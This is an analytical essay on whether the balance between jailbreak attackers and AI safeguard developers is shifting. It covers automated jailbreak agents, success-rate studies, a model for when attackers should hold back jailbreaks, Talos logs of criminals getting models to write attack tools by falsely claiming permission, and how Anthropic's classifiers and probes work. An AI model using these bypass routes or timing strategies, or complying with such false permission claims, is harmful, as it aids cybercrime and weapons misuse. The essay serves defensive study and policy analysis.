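
Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, argue that the balance has already shifted toward attackers. In their view, one capable model can replace a team of skilled people, and jailbreaking is now inexpensive and open to non-experts. They also warn of an "alignment regression", in which people use each new generation of models to weaken the safeguards of the previous one.

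Researchers instructed four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to jailbreak nine other models without further human help. For 68 of 70 harmful requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer to which AI judges gave the highest harm rating. When the researchers made the same requests directly, even the most compliant of the nine models gave such answers to only about 4 percent of them.

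The 97 percent success rate counts a request as a success if any pairing of attacking and target models succeeded, so it is less alarming than it sounds. DeepSeek-V3 gave maximally harmful answers to 63 of the 70 requests, but Claude 4 Sonnet gave them to only two. Among the attacking models, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90 percent of the requests, and Qwen3 235B on only 13 percent. An unskilled person in 2025 could therefore have automated attacks on many popular models, but would have got very little from the best-defended model in this test.

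Automated attackers also do well compared with people. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites results from 30 challenges in which 1,674 participants made 214,271 attempts. Automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5 percent, and manual ones 47.6 percent. The participants who wrote programs may have been more skilled, so automation probably doesn't account for the whole gap. On another set of 70 challenges, the best models solved up to 61 percent, and on difficult ones they were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators.

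Automated searches for attacks are cheap. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) had a coding agent write and repeatedly improve a program that attacks other models. The full run took about 15.4 hours and cost $116. On models not used in the run, the resulting attacks succeeded 17 percentage points more often than the strongest existing set in the comparison. On some of the better-defended models, where older attacks mostly failed, the gain was up to 16 points.

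The agent also took over some of the creative work. In a separate test against GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, the researchers varied how much the agent could change. Late in the run, 46 percent of its attacks succeeded when it could only adjust settings, 64 percent when it could add new attacks to a list, and 79 percent when it could rewrite the whole program. These results support the claim about skilled labour better than the price does, because an agent that only repeated human ideas faster would still need people to supply them.

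*AgenticRed* (2026) puts the cost of another automated search, which ran for five days, at roughly $500 to $1,000, mostly for renting computers. Both figures exclude the work of the researchers who built the systems, and a criminal would also have to replace accounts lost to bans. Neither figure is the price of a reusable universal jailbreak, which *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates separately for each model and type of harm. The UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 that it had automated the discovery of universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

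*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested automated attacks on three recent Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests that ranged from insults to cybercrime. Open-weight models carried out the attacks without a human expert, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed that the answer was harmful. The two kinds of attack tried on all three models succeeded 5.76 percent of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent against Fable 5 and 8.19 percent against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

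Fable 5's figure was low partly because it answered fewer requests. Under the more thorough of the two attacks, Fable 5 replied to 56 percent of the attempts, compared with 76 percent for Fable 5.1 and 91 percent for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts each model answered, success rates were much closer, at 9.7 percent for Fable 5, 10.1 percent for Opus 4.8 and 12.1 percent for Fable 5.1. If Fable 5 also declined more requests from honest users, some of its robustness came with more false positives.

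The simpler attack, which made one attempt and did not adapt to the model's replies, succeeded 0.42 percent of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63 percent of the time against Fable 5.1. Anthropic had loosened Fable 5.1's limits on some computer security work, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference, because both models gave almost no help with writing exploits and Fable 5.1 did worst on requests about psychological manipulation.

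Franco concludes that even the best models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated pressure. This is true for an attacker who wants any harmful answer at all, but less clear for one who needs dozens of particular answers, because a method that works on 8 percent of requests will leave most of a project unfinished. Automation also had limits in this study. Franco abandoned one type of search against Fable 5.1 because of its cost, and ready-made attacks that didn't adapt to the target succeeded at most 0.2 percent of the time in roughly 47,000 attempts on each of the two older models.

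The results also don't show on their own that Anthropic's safeguards got worse. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, so the rise may partly reflect a better attacker. But people who think attackers are gaining see better attacking models as a large part of the reason, since attackers can download a better one every few months without paying for its development.

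Defenders can automate as well. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training an attacking model on a scale comparable to some of the company's largest training runs of that kind, far larger than the $116 search. In one comparison against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios and human testers in 13 percent. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the company's hardest test of one type of attack, the new model failed a sixth as often as the best model from four months earlier. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so outsiders can't use it against other models.

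These results concern prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, an email or other material so that an AI agent acts against its own user. In misuse, the user is the attacker, and success against one problem may not carry over fully to the other. GPT-5.6 was also trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so its low failure rate against GPT-Red probably overstates how well it would do against a different attacker. OpenAI has since used similar methods against jailbreaks. For GPT-6 Astra, it repeated jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that they no longer worked, ran new automated searches for jailbreaks, and reported that the model was significantly more robust than its predecessor.

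Whether automation favours attackers may depend on who has the better model. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacking and target models. They first removed the refusals of the 22 attacking models so that all would cooperate. An attacker's average success rose almost in proportion to its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, but success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker.

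This pattern favors the developer of a leading model at release, because the open-weight models that outsiders can use for attacks are usually weaker. It also suggests that people will have less success jailbreaking models by hand as models overtake them, as Panfilov and colleagues explicitly forecast. The developer's advantage shrinks as better attackers appear, unless the developer updates the model. Resistance to attack also depends on more than capability. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attacks much better than their capability scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training, but later Llama models lost this advantage.

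Automation has therefore made skilled labour much less of a bottleneck, both for attackers and for developers testing their models. Developers can run larger searches than attackers and fix the jailbreaks they find, but an attacker needs to find only one that the developer missed.

### Jailbreaks kept in reserve

All of these measurements depend on attacks that somebody has chosen to reveal. The 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that the best attackers may have good reason to keep theirs secret. Using a jailbreak helps the developer find and fix it, so an attacker might do better to save it for next year's model, which may be able to do much more harm.

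The essay makes this precise with a simple model in which an attacker has a jailbreak and waits D months before using it. The chance that the jailbreak still works halves every h months, so after D months it is 2^(−D/h). The jailbreak might stop working because the developer improved its safeguards, someone else found and reported it, or it doesn't work on newer models.

Meanwhile, the models become more useful to the attacker. Suppose their capability doubles every t months, and each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. If it would bring in $100 now, it would bring in $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The value after D months is then 1 + D/t times today's value. Multiplying this by the chance that the jailbreak still works gives the expected value of waiting:

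U(D) = 2^(−D/h) × (1 + D/t).

To find the best time to use the jailbreak, we differentiate U and set the result to zero. The chance of survival shrinks at a constant proportional rate of (ln 2)/h per month, where ln 2 is about 0.693. The value grows at a proportional rate of 1/(t + D), which slows as D rises. The attacker should wait until the two rates are equal, which happens when t + D = h/ln 2. The best delay is therefore

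D = h/ln 2 − t,

or zero if that is negative.

The essay uses 4.3 months for t. According to the research organisation METR, the length of tasks that AI models can complete currently doubles about that often. The table shows the results for different half-lives.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance that it still works by then | Expected value compared with immediate use |
|---|---|---|---|
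| 2 months | none | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 times |

If jailbreaks have a half-life of a year, an attacker who holds one for 13 months will probably find that it no longer works. Waiting still pays off more on average, because a jailbreak that survives will be worth about four times as much. If the half-life is below about 3 months, the attacker has no reason to wait.

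Nobody has measured the half-life of a secret jailbreak. Anthropic's estimate that it can often fix a flaw within ten days applies only to flaws it knows about. The essay cites an estimate by Ablon and Bogart that secret flaws in ordinary software last a median of about five years. With that figure, the formula gives a delay of almost seven years, which few attackers would accept. Jailbreaks probably don't last nearly as long, because developers replace AI models much more often than most software companies rewrite their products.

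In Franco's results, the three Anthropic models failed on largely different requests, so a stored prompt that worked on one might be useless on its replacement. But the same automated search got harmful answers from all three, so an attacker who saves a general method may be able to wait longer than one who saves a particular prompt. A developer that retests old jailbreaks on each new model, as OpenAI did with Astra, can catch only the ones it has already seen.

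The best delay also depends heavily on how the jailbreak's value is assumed to grow with capability. If each doubling in capability doubled the value instead of adding a fixed amount, an attacker with a half-life longer than 4.3 months would do best to wait forever. If the value stopped growing, the attacker would do best to act at once. The essay acknowledges that its assumption of a fixed increase could be wrong in either direction.

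Impatience greatly shortens the attacker's best delay. Suppose a jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months, but the attacker also values a gain half as much for every six months it takes to arrive. Together, these effects act like a half-life of four months, and the best delay falls from 13 months to about six weeks. A criminal who needs money this month, or who might be in prison next year, is likely to be at least that impatient, though a state intelligence service may not be.

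The model also treats a jailbreak as something an attacker uses once. An attacker who could use it a few times without alerting the developer could profit now and still keep it for later. The essay mentions this possibility but leaves it out of the calculation. It offers no direct evidence of stockpiling, but its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups stockpile jailbreaks, by analogy with groups that collect secret software flaws. The author also argues that many skilled people haven't started jailbreaking because current models aren't yet useful enough to them.

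Records of what real attackers do are a partial test of these ideas. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's security research group, Talos, analysed logs that attackers' AI tools had left on computers. The researchers found no sophisticated jailbreaks. Usually, the attacker just claimed to have permission and the model complied.

Models sometimes objected, but often too late or too inconsistently to stop the attacker. One person, who apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, got a model to write software for flooding websites with traffic. The model later resisted repeated requests for changes, but it had already delivered a basic working version. Another attacker switched to an uncensored model after a refusal, then used it to break into at least one app and copy a database of more than 1,300 users. A third could not get a model to run an exploit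 against a live website without written authorisation, but succeeded in other conversations by briefly claiming to own the target.

The attackers' own skill made a large difference. Novices produced tools that worked poorly and couldn't improve them. In one operation, an inexperienced developer had a model try about 1.9 million passwords without a single successful login. More advanced users built systems that could carry out much of an intrusion unattended, and one group used such a system against a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia. These logs complicate the argument from automation, because many novices found it easier to get past the safeguards than to use the help they got. Biasini of Cisco still advised companies, "Don't trust model guardrails" (Axios, *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026).

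The logs are partly consistent with the idea that attackers are holding back strong jailbreaks. Someone who can get help by claiming to own a server has no reason to use up a valuable jailbreak, or even to look for one. The weak attacks in these logs therefore don't show that stronger ones are rare. They also don't show that attackers have stronger ones in reserve, because attackers who had none would behave the same way.

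The logs are evidence against the idea that skilled attackers are generally waiting for better models, at least in computer crime, where some already get a great deal from current ones. The logs are weaker evidence about patient attackers, because Talos could study only people who had left their logs where researchers could find them. A group careful enough to save a jailbreak for a year would probably be careful about its logs too.

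Talos also gives no overall refusal rate and no comparison with earlier years, so its evidence shows how easily attackers got past safeguards, but not whether this is getting easier. For much of the work in these logs, it took almost no effort. It would probably take more for biological weapons, where developers use stricter filters and have fewer legitimate customers to turn away. In computer security, honest and criminal requests can look alike, and falsely claiming to have permission takes no effort.

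A sudden change in the attacks themselves would be better evidence of stockpiling. In the essay's model, capability rises smoothly, but in practice it jumps when developers release new AI systems, so attackers would have the most reason to use saved jailbreaks soon after a large jump. If unusually strong attacks regularly appeared within weeks of such releases, too soon for anyone to have developed them from scratch, that would suggest that attackers had been holding them back.

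## The view that defenders who invest are gaining

People who think defenders are gaining argue that an expert now needs hours or days to break the best-guarded models, where it used to take minutes, because a few developers put work into guarding them. They don't claim that any model is unbreakable. They see easy attacks mostly as a sign that a company has put little work into safeguards, either overall or for a particular subject.

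### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff test safeguards by attacking them and recording how long it takes to break them. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older system and more than seven hours in the newer one, roughly 40 times as long.

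In both tests, expert testers worked on the same subject and found a universal jailbreak that made the model comply with a high share of the requests it was trained to refuse. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so the extra hours didn't produce a better result.

The tester had to invent a jailbreak for the newer system, though, while the one used against the older system was already public and only had to be found and applied. The 10 minutes don't include the time spent inventing that public jailbreak, which may have been days. Part of the 40-fold gain therefore reflects whether a developer had closed a known hole. Closing known holes still helps a lot against novices, who depend on what others publish, but the gain is weaker evidence of protection against skilled attackers, who can invent their own jailbreaks.

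The institute didn't name the systems or publish what their developers spent on safeguards, so nobody can say how far the cost ratio moved. The ratio improved for defenders if the newer system's safeguards cost less than about 40 times as much as the older one's. That seems likely for two products of large companies, but a developer that went from almost no safeguards to several layers could have increased its spending by a large factor.

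The institute also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested and saw much less progress outside biology. Davies cites one model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. Some models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

This unevenness supports the claim that investment matters. The 30-fold gap within one model probably comes from classifiers and training that the developer aimed at biology, where blocking requests also inconveniences fewer honest users. General intelligence can't explain the gap, because it should make a model that is hard to break on biology hard to break on other subjects too.

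The institute tested the link with capability more directly, using data from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan AI. It compared the success rate of selected attacks on each model with the model's score on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for slightly less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. More capable models were a little more robust on average, but nowhere near 40 times more. A more capable model can also be easier to attack if it becomes too capable for the weaker classifiers that monitor it.

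Panfilov and colleagues, by contrast, found that attacks failed much more often once the target was more capable than the attacker. Their attackers were AI models, whereas people devised the attacks in the competition, so both findings can be right. A capable model may resist a weaker model's attacks but still be fooled by a clever person. Developers therefore can't count on the next model to be safer just because it is more capable.

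The institute had not published a second Trends Report by late October 2026, but one of its newer results suggests that the gains have spread beyond biology. In spring 2026 its testers attacked the computer security safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that they needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. A few months earlier, Davies had quoted 10 minutes for harms other than biological misuse, though his figure came from another model and may have covered easier subjects than hacking.

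In its account of preparing Astra, OpenAI says it has strengthened its computer security safeguards with every launch since February 2026, when it first rated a model as highly capable in that field. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for computer security, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent. These figures count only the models' own refusals, not any requests blocked by classifiers.

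### How Anthropic built its classifiers

The two papers on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers give the most detailed public account of how defenders make such gains. Sharma and colleagues started with a list of written rules, which they call a constitution, describing both what the classifiers should block and what they should allow. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

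An AI model without refusal training then wrote questions for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software created more examples by translating and rewording these and applying known jailbreaks to them, and another model generated further attacks. The researchers added harmless text from contractors to teach the classifiers what innocent requests look like. They did not need to collect real conversations about weapons, and they could cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples.

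They used the examples to train two classifiers. One read the user's request. The other read the answer as it appeared and estimated, after each token (a word or part of a word), how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If any estimate rose above a set threshold, the system stopped the answer.

Because a single high estimate is enough to stop an answer, the highest estimate so far matters more than the latest one. But training on the highest estimate alone was unstable, since the classifier then learns from only one point in each answer. The researchers therefore moved gradually from one to the other. If p_t is the estimate after t tokens, they trained the classifier on

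(1 − ω) × p_t + ω × max(p_1, …, p_t),

and raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They estimate that participants spent a total of 4,720 hours trying (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. At about the same level of detail as an unguarded model, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all of their reports.

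Sharma and colleagues used this best result to estimate how much the classifiers might hinder a harmful project with many steps. If an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting one at all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. For 20 steps, it is about 1 in 27,000. The calculation assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others. That assumption fails for a universal jailbreak, because someone who has one will probably get past the safeguards at every step. An attacker may also be able to use a textbook to fill in the details missing from a vague answer.

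The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict to sell. The researchers then expanded the list of permitted subjects, used more varied training examples, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. They tested a version that guarded against chemical weapons questions on kinds of jailbreaks they had left out of its training. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 percent with refusal training alone to fewer than 5 percent.

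This version refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000, though it refused people asking about chemistry more often. It also needed the 23.7 percent extra computing that made the early classifiers expensive to run. But only automated tests had shown that it was robust. People had spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, which was too impractical to use, so the paper did not show that one system could be both practical and hard for people to jailbreak.

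It did show that the choice of safeguard matters. On a sample of requests from the human testing, attacks succeeded about 16 percent of the time against a model with no safeguards, and refusal training lowered that only to 14 percent. The rate was low even without safeguards because testers had often reworded the questions so much that the answers were no longer very useful. Adding the classifier for requests cut the rate to 2 percent, and adding the one for answers cut it to 0.5 percent. The researchers had also tried training the model on attacks that had worked, but the protection didn't reliably carry over to new settings.

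Classifiers caught more attacks without blocking more harmless requests when they were larger or were trained on more data or more varied examples. In this case, a developer got more protection by spending more on the same design. But the attacks stayed the same while the defence grew, as in Canale's study of spam filters, so we can infer little about what happens when both sides spend more.

### Making the defence cheaper

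Cunningham and colleagues wanted to make the classifiers stronger and reduce the compute they used. Further testing had found weaknesses in the original design, partly because the classifier that checked answers had no access to the questions. They replaced the two classifiers with one that checked questions and answers together. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they added a smaller classifier to screen conversations first and pass on only the suspicious ones.

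The final version replaced that smaller classifier with a linear probe, which multiplies the numbers inside the main model by learned weights and adds up the results. The probe adds very little computation. For one example model, it would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

The researchers trained the probe on conversations that each had a single label, harmful or harmless. But the probe has to score an answer before it is finished, and a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. The researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't block an answer. In training, they also gave more weight to the points where the probe's harm score was highest, so that it could learn to give a harmless opening a low score and still give a high one when harmful content appeared.

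In the finished system, the probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the decision rests on both their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Using the probe and the classifier together works better than using two separate classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Defence in depth depends on this difference, which the researchers measured.

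The table compares four versions, including the researchers' rebuild of the original design. A jailbreak is classed as serious here if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version | Computing, compared with the original design | Serious jailbreaks found | Test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
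| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The safeguard's lower computing requirement is the clearest gain. If the original design added about 24 percent to the computing needed to run the model, as in the earlier paper, the final one would add less than 1 percent, which is little enough for a developer to use it on all traffic.

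The gain in robustness is less certain than it looks. Testers found one serious jailbreak per 53,000 queries in the original design and one per 198,000 in the final version, but the second figure is based on a single jailbreak. At the original rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 jailbreaks on average, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. The final version may be no more robust than the third, but it is much cheaper, and the tests don't suggest that the savings made it weaker.

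The figures for refused traffic need similar care, because the share refused fell only from 0.073 to 0.05 percent between the first and last of the four versions in the table, and the two middle versions refused even less. The paper's comparison with the earlier paper's 0.38 percent suggests a much larger improvement. Still, the final version burdened honest users very little, and this time the researchers measured that burden on the same system that people had spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking.

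The number of queries needed to find a serious jailbreak rose about 3.7-fold, while the computing needed for defence fell to less than a twenty-eighth of its earlier level. Queries per unit of defensive computing therefore rose by a factor of about 100. This ratio leaves out the salaries of a large research team, and queries don't measure the full effort and expense of an attack. But those omissions seem very unlikely to turn the gain into a loss for the defender, at least against the people who took part in these tests.

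Safeguards can also make a successful jailbreak less useful. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by giving Claude Opus 4 a multiple-choice science test. It normally got 74.2 percent right, but only 49 percent and 32.3 percent under two methods that attackers had used to get past the older classifiers. Guessing on the four-choice questions would have scored 25 percent. An attacker who has to weaken the model to get an answer may get a wrong one, and a novice wouldn't know it was wrong.

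Better jailbreaks seem to avoid this penalty. The UK AI Security Institute says the universal jailbreaks its experts found produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

### Bounties and repairs

Developers can buy a lot of testing for a small part of their budgets. Anthropic paid $95,000 for the attacks on its prototype, or about $20 per estimated hour of work, because most participants earned little or nothing. Cunningham and colleagues later raised the top prize to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrow ones, and gave testers practice questions and the grading criteria. These figures exclude the cost of running the programme and reading the reports.

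Such tests can find problems unrelated to the AI. One report on the prototype seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let users see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Even a perfect classifier would not have prevented this, but such an error is easy to fix once someone reports it.

Repairing the classifier itself takes longer. Because the training examples come from written rules, developers can add the new kind of attack, generate thousands of variations and retrain without waiting to collect real cases. They then have to check that the new classifier still stops old attacks and doesn't block too many harmless requests. Anthropic's estimate of one to ten days for many repairs includes this work.

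Fast repairs can make more work for an attacker even if they never make a jailbreak harder to find. Suppose someone needs a model's help for eight weeks, and each new jailbreak takes seven hours to find. If the first one keeps working, the attacker spends only seven hours. If the developer notices and repairs each one after two weeks, the attacker needs four, which takes 28 hours, and has to avoid being banned each time. Repairing each one after one week would double the attacker's time to 56 hours.

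Repairs also preserve the 40-fold gain that the UK AI Security Institute measured. Once someone publishes a jailbreak that took seven hours to invent, the next person may need only 10 minutes to apply it, as the institute's tester did with the older system. Later attackers face the longer time only if the developer has already blocked the published jailbreak.

All of this depends on the developer learning about the jailbreak. Bounties give people who find one a reason to report it, but a state intelligence service won't do so for $35,000. Government testers help more with sophisticated attacks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how American and British government testers built an automated system that produced an effective universal jailbreak, which Anthropic then used to improve its safeguards. UK AISI has also been testing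 OpenAI's biology safeguards continuously since May 2025, not only before launches.

Fixes are also hard for outsiders to verify. After the institute broke GPT-5.5's computer security safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but according to The Decoder the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI has since changed, and nobody outside the company has published a figure for the released version.

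### Whether the gain is a trend

The AI Security Institute found the change from minutes to hours by comparing two systems, in the subject that developers guard best. The British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the change as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations", which makes it sound like a general rate of progress.

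Luck could also have affected the result, since the institute gives only one search time for each system. If a search is equally likely to succeed at any moment, search times follow an exponential distribution. Times of 10 minutes and seven hours would then be consistent with average search times that differ by anywhere from about 2-fold to 800-fold (a 90 percent interval). The newer system was probably harder to break, but two search times are too little evidence to project a further 40-fold gain every six months.

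Several kinds of evidence together make a better case for a trend. Successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers became cheaper to run without becoming easier to break, OpenAI's refusal rates rose from one model to the next, and the institute needed hours to get past the safeguards on a subject that had previously received less protection. These measurements use different scales, but they come from different teams and mostly show safeguards improving. The best models are still vulnerable, as Franco found that both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 gave harmful answers under sustained automated pressure. Those tests ranged from insults to cybercrime, and Anthropic's strictest classifiers don't try to block most of that content.

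There is therefore good evidence that determined developers can make selected kinds of misuse much harder. The evidence for safeguards in general is much weaker, and OpenAI's results show that gains can have drawbacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handled difficult harmful requests better than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. On the company's biology tests, however, Astra refused slightly more harmless prompts than before.

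### When attackers adapt

Developers' claims that nobody has found a universal jailbreak are usually based on attempts by a particular group over a particular period. These results have not held up well. No one found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's prototype, but testers later found four in the rebuilt version of the original design, after an average of 27 hours each. This is partly because the prototype blocked nearly half of all traffic, while the rebuilt version blocked almost none.

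The same thing happened with the version that put a small classifier in front of a larger one. Participants in the bounty programme found no jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the programme did, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute has since automated such searches.

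However, attackers had to work harder each time. Jailbreaks didn't go back to taking 10 minutes, as they had on the older system in the institute's comparison, and some required tools that most people couldn't have built. Defenders therefore kept their gain against novices and against skilled people with only a few evenings to spare. But if a group can build or obtain such tools, its software may do overnight what would take an expert a week. The expert hours needed for a jailbreak would then fall even if the safeguards stayed just as strong.

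Davies expects both sides to keep improving. In two years of testing, his team has met every advance by defenders with more sophisticated attacks, and he thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated opponents. He also says that six months earlier he would have been very happy to hear that a model would take his team seven hours to break. These judgements are compatible if investment delays most attackers but never stops the best ones.

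### Developers as judges of their own products

Much of the evidence for this view comes from companies that sell the models. Anthropic employees wrote both papers on the company's classifiers, chose the test questions and decided what counted as a jailbreak. OpenAI hasn't released the tests behind Astra's rise from 59 to 91.5 percent. It also retests old jailbreaks and trains its models to resist attacks, so a high score may partly reflect training against attacks similar to those in the test.

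The companies also judge reports that their safeguards have failed. When a researcher claimed in June 2026 to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic examined the examples. It concluded that some hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic may well be right, but outsiders had no way to check.

How to classify a jailbreak is also partly a matter of judgement. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and that it called the jailbreak behind the US government's export controls potentially "narrow". Anthropic later rated the same jailbreak as minor, a lower grade on its scale.

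The papers do contain facts that a company seeking only publicity would probably have left out. Sharma and colleagues report the 44 percent refusal rate, and Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that outside experts broke one of their systems. The testers in the bounty programmes also stood to earn money by proving Anthropic wrong.

More importantly, outsiders have found the same broad pattern. The UK AI Security Institute depends on developers for some of its access, but it doesn't sell models, and it has reported both progress and that it broke every system it tested. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on models from two other companies were broken.

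## The view that there is no single balance to measure

Sceptics doubt that there is one balance that could shift, an assumption shared by people who say attackers are gaining and people who say defenders are. Their arguments come mostly from political scientists who wrote about tanks, railways and computer worms, and support three claims of very different strength. The strongest is that the offense–defense balance has no settled meaning, so there is nothing to measure. A more moderate claim is that the term has a meaning but nobody can obtain the numbers. The weakest is that people can measure a balance, but only between a particular attacker and a particular defender, and that the results don't combine into a verdict on attack and defence in general.

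### Too many definitions

Jack Levy, a political scientist, complained in 1984 that scholars were using the term "offense–defense balance" for incompatible things. Some meant how easily an army can take territory, others the features of particular weapons, and others the reward for striking first. A finding about one of these need not hold for another. For example, nuclear missiles can make a country almost impossible to conquer, but if they are easy to destroy on the ground, they can also give its enemy a strong reason to strike first.

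The confusion persisted in 2001, when Lynn-Jones distinguished four definitions that scholars were still using (*Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*). The table shows what each would mean for safeguards.

| What determines the balance | Question about safeguards |
|---|---|
| Technology, with one value for the whole world | Do current AI methods make jailbreaks cheap compared with blocking them, whoever is involved? |
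| Technology plus geography, politics and alliances (Van Evera) | Do other conditions, such as where models run and how far developers cooperate, also make attacks easier? |
| The circumstances of one pair of opponents (Glaser and Kaufmann) | What must this attacker spend to get this kind of help from this model? |
| How well each side uses its forces (Stephen Biddle) | How skilfully do the developer and the attacker use what they have? |

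These questions can have different answers in the same year. Suppose engineers invent a cheaper classifier, more people start running open-weight models at home, and one company forgets to fix a published jailbreak. The technology has shifted toward defenders, the wider conditions have shifted toward attackers, and some of that company's customers can now get help with harmful tasks for almost nothing.

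Lynn-Jones defended the theory against its critics in 1995 and still found many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive in 2001. But that year he advised his colleagues to stop looking for "the" balance, treat each definition as the basis of a separate theory, and choose whichever suits what they want to explain.

That seems a good answer to Levy. Having several definitions is a problem only when people don't say which one they are using. The cost ratio, with a stated level of success, is a clear enough definition for safeguards, and two people who disagree about its value are disagreeing about facts. But Levy's complaint applies to much of the public argument. When Hagendorff and colleagues wrote that the balance had shifted toward attackers, they were referring to unskilled people and a range of popular models. The UK AI Security Institute's 40-fold gain for defenders concerned experts,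 two leading systems and biology. Both can be right, and they conflict only if one is treated as a claim about safeguards in general.

### Whether a technology takes sides

Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, looked at four major changes in military technology since 1850: railways, better artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. He disputed military thinkers' common practice of sorting such inventions into those that help attackers and those that help defenders. He concluded that technology can occasionally favour one side, but that leaders' beliefs about this have little effect on the likelihood of war. This is close to the opposite of what Van Evera inferred from his historical cases.

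Lynn-Jones conceded that states often misunderstand what a new weapon can do, and that political and military skill affect how they use it. He suggested that technology might matter only when it gives one side an extreme advantage. Nuclear weapons come closest to giving such an advantage, because of the threat of retaliation. Yet even with these weapons to protect them, the United States and the Soviet Union ran a vigorous arms race, which two secure states should not have needed.

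The part of Lieber's argument that deals with war does not apply to safeguards, because nobody uses the cost of a jailbreak to predict war. The rest is a useful warning about claims such as "automation favours attackers". Gautam and colleagues' $116 search and OpenAI's GPT-Red use broadly the same technology. Which side gains from it depends on who has the better attacking model and on whether the developer fixes the weaknesses the search finds.

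Still, some technology in this field does favour one side, and more clearly than railways do. The probes that Anthropic's researchers built into their classifiers help whoever runs the model block requests, and are of little use to outsiders. Releasing a model's weights helps attackers, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the probes. An open-weight release is probably the closest to Lynn-Jones's extreme case, because the developer loses most of its defences at once, however good they were.

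### Whose skill counts

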